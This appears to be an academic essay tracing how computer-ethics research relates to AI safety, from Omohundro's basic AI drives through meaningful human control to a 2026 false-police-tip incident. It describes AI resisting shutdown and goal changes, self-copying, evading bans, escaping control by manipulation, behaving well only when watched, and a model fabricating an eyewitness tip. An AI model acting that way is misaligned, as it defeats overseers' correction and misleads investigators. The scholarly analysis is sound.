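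U(o) is the value the agent assigns to outcome *o*, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action *a*. The sum covers all possible outcomes. Omohundro expects powerful systems to move towards this pattern, because a system that can improve itself has a reason to remove its own inconsistencies.

Suppose the robot's utility U is the number of chess games it plays. If somebody unplugs it, it plays no more. If the robot can foresee this and has an easy way to prevent it, doing so has higher expected utility, even if the robot has no fear of death or survival instinct.

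The same calculation gives the robot other subgoals. If it were reprogrammed to prefer draughts, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its present goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would want computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors. It might also copy itself, so that losing one machine mattered less. Programmers could forbid it to change its own code, but it would try to get around the ban, perhaps by building another machine to do the forbidden work.

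Omohundro allowed for exceptions. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, a system changes its goals to include revenge, because a visible commitment to retaliate may deter attackers.

Many people rejected the argument outright. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls red-faced audience members standing up to shout at him. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes the more careful objection that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves it searches, so more computing power could never lead it to consider being unplugged.

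That objection is correct for a program that considers only legal chess moves. But Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to achieve its goal, so the objection only limits which machines his argument covers. The claim that powerful systems must come to maximise expected utility is more doubtful. The economic result shows that inconsistent agents can lose out, but it does not show that training or self-improvement will remove every inconsistency. The pressure to gather resources also depends on the goal, since a robot that wanted to play a single game this afternoon would have little use for money.

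### The same robot in both frameworks

Suppose the chess robot breaks into a hospital's computers for more processing power, and a patient dies. Floridi and Sanders would call the robot a moral agent and the source of an evil, and would have people modify, isolate or delete it. Matthias would ask whether anybody could have predicted the break-in. If the robot had learned the method while in use, perhaps nobody could fairly be blamed. Johnson would ask who gave the robot that goal and connected it to a network. Moor would ask whether a better robot could have recognised that patients matter more than chess.

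These are good questions, but they leave out the robot's reason to resist whatever people do next. People can't get rid of a faulty program by deleting it if it has already copied itself, or repair it if it blocks access to its code. Floridi and Sanders imagined a commercial version of Menace, a game-playing machine, and counted it as unethical if it kept losing, because customers might stop buying the game. They did not consider a machine that would do harm in order to win. When Matthias wrote about losing control, he meant that people could not predict or supervise a machine, not that it would work against them.

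Omohundro's framework predicts the break-in before anybody has built the robot, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the death or whether anybody had the right to release such a machine. He ends his talk by calling for AI that includes human values, without saying whose values or how to include them. Machine ethicists were already working on that problem. On his reasoning, their success could create a new danger, because a machine with a slightly wrong moral theory would protect that theory as strongly as the robot protects its goal of playing chess.

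### Contact, and the date of a field

Omohundro addressed robot ethics directly at the workshop in Memphis on 3 March 2008. Ron Arkin had just spoken about the ethics of military robots, and had joked that some listeners might wish the subject were chess machines. Omohundro responded that even a chess robot could be dangerous. This exchange is a traceable link between robot ethics and the study of very powerful AI, but a weak one, because Arkin was speaking about weapons and Omohundro's talk mentions none of the journal's authors. Omohundro's argument reached AI safety instead through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who refined it in 2012.

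That year Oxford hosted AGI-Impacts, a conference on the effects of artificial general intelligence. Müller calls it the first conference on the ethics of AI and says the subject became a field only then. If he is right, AI ethics began with questions about very powerful machines, and the CEPE tradition was at most part of its prehistory.

Earlier publications make this hard to accept. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, made the case for machine ethics in the same magazine that published Moor's classification. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, reported that engineers and scholars were already writing articles, attending conference workshops and starting experiments. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, described a "new field of inquiry" that still went by several names. Cambridge University Press reprinted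 Johnson's paper as *Computer Systems* (2011) in a volume called *Machine Ethics*.

Müller himself mentions Moor's earlier plea for machine ethics. His date of 2012 is easier to defend if a field must have its own institutions, since he also describes digital ethics as marginal within philosophy until recently. Even then, 2012 marks a stage in the growth of AI ethics, not its beginning, because scholars had been debating moral machines for years, several of them in the journal that CEPE's founder helped to start.

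## Distance, dispute and contact with AI safety, 2015 to 2026

### What CEPE invites

CEPE now concentrates on AI, but its organisers have not asked for papers on the dangers that Omohundro described. INSEIT's *CEPE 2025*, the call for papers for a conference in Rome, made AI the main theme and listed 25 topics, including algorithmic bias, privacy, personhood, warfare and AI in science fiction, but not alignment or existential risk. Neither subject appears in *CEPE 2023*, for a meeting in Chicago where Brey and Nissenbaum gave the keynote lectures, or among the 23 topics in *CEPE 2027*, the call for the next conference, in Turku, Finland.

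The organisers of the 2027 conference want people to learn from earlier work in the field, as Stahl hoped newcomers to AI ethics would. Their topics include lessons from the history of computer ethics and "What new ICT ethicists should read about old ICT ethicists" (ICT stands for information and communication technology).

A call for papers shows what organisers hoped to receive, which may differ from what speakers presented. All three lists were open-ended, and in 2025 a paper on alignment could have gone under "autonomous systems and moral decision-making". Still, the lists gave alignment researchers little reason to think the conference was meant for them.

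A recent call for papers from the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* gives a similar impression. In *AI, Judgment and Rules*, Gori (2025) invited papers for a special issue on whether automated decisions can replace human judgement. Gori quoted "from judgment to calculation", the subtitle of Weizenbaum's 1976 book, and asked how organisations put human oversight into practice. AI safety researchers also study oversight, but Gori's examples are welfare benefits, pre-trial detention and asylum, not machines that escape control.

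### Two studies of the wider divide

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety also work largely apart from each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studies co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, selected using keywords and then a language model from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among researchers with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were within the same field.

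The camps overlap more than this figure suggests. Just over half of those authors (2,328 of 4,564) had work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller also state that 5% of papers provide over 85% of the connections between the camps, but the closest figure in their detailed results is for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would happen even without a divide.

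A different test gives better evidence of separation. In the network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, research organisations and individual researchers. From the titles and abstracts, they found that ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination and exclusion, while safety papers dealt most often with badly specified systems. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The two sets of papers also grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers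 came to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent similarity.

They distinguish four ways in which the fields can deal with their disagreements:

- In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other.
- In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the disagreement.
- In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences or committees but pursue separate agendas.
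- In critical bridging, they set out where they disagree and work together on problems they share.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer the last of these. They warn that coexistence lets one field rediscover the other's concepts without citing them.

Neither study sampled CEPE or *Ethics and Information Technology*, so neither measures how far the CEPE tradition is from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller do cite, in passing, a 2021 article on the long history of AI ethics. Keith Miller, INSEIT's contact in the United States and Johnson's co-author in 2008, co-wrote that article.

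### Who put the knife in the robot's hand?

In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Johnson, INSEIT's first president, and Verdicchio responded to public warnings that AI might escape control or wipe out humanity. They argued that these warnings confuse human autonomy, the capacity to choose and act freely, with machine autonomy, which means only that a machine's course of action depends on conditions it meets while running, without anybody stepping in.

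One of the examples Johnson and Verdicchio give is a robot that waters gardens according to soil humidity. Its owners may not know which garden it is in, because they don't know what its sensors have detected. But they can be sure that it won't do anything its program and mechanical parts don't allow. Johnson and Verdicchio say this remains true of machines that learn. A Microsoft program on Twitter learned racial slurs from other users but did not learn to use internet banking.

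Johnson and Verdicchio call the other mistake sociotechnical blindness, by which they mean overlooking the people who make AI work. A trading program, for example, has no effect on the world until people connect it to an exchange and treat its output as a trade. They therefore use "AI system" for the program together with the people and institutions around it. In their view, no future form of AI is inevitable, because people must first decide what to fund, build and connect.

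In a companion paper, *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio apply this to Omohundro's chess robot and ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" To kill someone, the robot would need sensors to locate the victim and an arm that could use a weapon. Chess requires much less, so somebody must have chosen to add these abilities. They respond similarly to Matthias, who had imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child. They argue that the designers who gave the dog the goal of saving power should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

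*AI Anxiety* accepts that people may release AI without adequate limits, that it can then go out of control, and that switching it off will be more disruptive as society comes to depend on it. It advises the public to "follow the humans" by watching the people who invest in AI, test it and decide when it is ready.

This is good advice about responsibility, but the question about the knife is a weaker reply to Omohundro. A chess robot with an internet connection doesn't need a knife, because it can send messages, spend money or persuade somebody to help. Omohundro's argument doesn't require human freedom either. Identifying who set the robot's goal doesn't show that this person foresaw the result or can still stop it.

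Johnson and Verdicchio also wrote that the machines in such scenarios were impossible with existing computing and would remain so for the foreseeable future. That forecast is now less convincing in one respect, because AI models can operate websites and write and run their own code. Their equipment limits what they can do far less than a robot vacuum cleaner's does.

### The case against existential risk, in the journal

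*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), comes close to a safety researcher's reply to Johnson and Verdicchio. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tries to reduce extreme risks from technology. The paper appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, so the journal has now published a defence of research on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues say that hardly any scholars have set out the opposing case systematically, and mention a 2022 paper by Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. They don't cite Johnson and Verdicchio's 2017 article, even though Johnson was one of the journal's founding editors, which suggests that the two debates have had little contact.

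The argument closest to Johnson and Verdicchio's is what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty. On this argument, AI threatens humanity only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious, and society already has reasons to correct these failings, so it need not spend much on studying superintelligent machines. To support the claim that such reasons exist, Swoboda and colleagues point to value-sensitive design and responsible innovation, two programmes with ties to the CEPE tradition.

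They object that "frailty" can become too broad. If every harmful decision counts as frailty, then human frailty lies behind every disaster involving technology, but this gives no guidance. To find out which failings matter most, researchers may have to study the extreme scenarios that, on this argument, they should neglect. The same objection applies to "follow the humans", because somebody always made the decision, and an investigator still has to know which decisions are dangerous.

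Another argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself, hack into other systems and manipulate the people trying to stop it. They see more hope in deciding not to build it, but doubt that people will recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. Their example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, which no leading laboratory observed.

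Much of this reply depends on the definition of superintelligence. A machine that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion would probably defeat their attempts to control it, but the definition doesn't show that anybody will build one or that its goals will conflict with people's goals. Swoboda and colleagues agree with Johnson and Verdicchio that the decisions people make before such a machine exists matter most, but the two groups disagree about how far to trust people to make those decisions well.

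The remaining argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. California's governor, for instance, signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. They also note that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. Some of their evidence comes from a blog post's analysis of search trends and funding, which is too weak to rule out a modest distraction. They accept that some trade-offs are likely.

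### Alignment and meaningful human control

Van den Hoven, CEPE's founder, approached the problem by asking what kind of control people need over machines that act without them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control", but engineers and officials had no detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions, drawing on value-sensitive design and on philosophical work about free will:

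- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

They illustrate tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow. The program was tracking the background instead of the animal, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. AI safety researchers worry about the same kind of failure, in which a system does well in training for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute a similar story, about tanks and cloudy skies, to "Yudowsky",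 apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research.

Tracking resembles alignment if alignment means doing what particular people intend. Neither guarantees good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that if a commander knows a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is to blame.

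The usual definition of alignment leaves out tracing. A machine could do exactly what people want and still fail the tracing condition because nobody understood the machine. The condition also explains how a responsibility gap can arise without bad intentions. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

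The two conditions are less useful against a machine that behaves well only while people are watching. Such a machine fails the tracking condition, but the condition includes no method for detecting the failure.

### A false tip to the police

An incident in 2026 shows how the two approaches differ in practice. The AI company Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip to police* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October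 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

An alignment researcher would begin with the difference between the instruction and what Anthropic wanted. Sending a tip is an obvious example task for a page that collects tips, so the model may have followed its instruction literally. But Anthropic presumably did not want it to mislead a murder investigation. Nothing in these reports suggests that the model was protecting itself or gathering resources, so the incident is not evidence for Omohundro's drives. The remedy would be to train the model to recognise when a literal reading of a task goes against the task's purpose, and to stop.

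Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions fit the case well, though they were published eight years earlier. The model failed to track the reasons against sending the tip, such as the investigators' need for truthful information. Filling in the same form on a practice copy of the site would have harmed nobody, and a system that tracked those reasons would have treated the real site differently. Their account also allows a remedy that doesn't change the model. They suggest keeping self-driving cars in separate lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists, and a company could likewise test its models on copies of websites.

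Tracing is harder to judge. Somebody at Anthropic may have understood beforehand that the model could submit forms to real organisations, and accepted responsibility for that risk. Or each person may have assumed that somebody else had checked. The company's report to the police, 81 days after the event, shows that it acknowledged the incident, but not that anyone had the advance understanding that tracing requires. Johnson and Verdicchio would reasonably ask who gave the model access to live websites, but the model could invent a witness without anyone instructing it to.

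### An award and an algorithm

In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute honoured Moor, Friedman and Omohundro together. The institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) credits Moor, who had died, with defining computer ethics, Friedman with founding value-sensitive design, and Omohundro with work that was "foundational" to understanding AI safety. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, said people could trace current debates about aligning technology with human values to the three winners.

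Unlike INSEIT's Weizenbaum Award, this prize came from outsiders. It shows that by 2024 a prominent AI safety organisation knew of Moor and Friedman and wanted to count computer ethics among the origins of its own concerns. It doesn't show that Omohundro had used Moor's work, or that alignment researchers had adopted Friedman's methods. The institute reserves the award for people who have not received enough recognition, so the choice of Moor and Friedman does little to suggest that safety researchers had already been reading them.

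An earlier contact was a 2018 paper on alignment in *Ethics and Information Technology*, "Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem", by the computer scientist Peter Vamplew and colleagues. They argued that ethical, legal and safety rules all require a machine to weigh several objectives that may conflict. Designers often combine these into one number for the machine to maximise. They proposed instead keeping a separate score for each objective and choosing between actions by a rule that does more than add the scores up.

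Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine in one of three ways, each scored from 0 to 10:

| Option | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Race through the corridors | 10 | 0 |
| Wait until the corridors are empty | 0 | 10 |
| Drive slowly around people | 4 | 4 |

Most people would probably want the robot to drive slowly. But if it maximises a weighted sum, with weight *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on safety, it never will. Driving slowly always scores 4, whatever the weight:

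4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

Racing scores 10*w* and waiting scores 10(1 − *w*), so at least one always scores 5 or more. Changing the weights only switches the robot between racing, which is reckless, and waiting, which is useless. A threshold avoids this. If the robot discards any option with a safety score below 3 and then picks the fastest of the rest, it drives slowly.

The example shows a problem with weighted sums, not with every way of using a single number. A robot that judged each option by its lower score would also drive slowly. Someone must still choose the objectives and the threshold, which in a hospital means asking patients and staff what they consider safe enough, much as one would in Friedman's empirical studies. The paper nevertheless directly connected the CEPE tradition's journal with technical work on alignment, seven years before the journal published Swoboda and colleagues.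 In both cases, researchers brought a problem from AI safety to the journal's readers, which is not evidence that the tradition's own ideas had reached AI safety.
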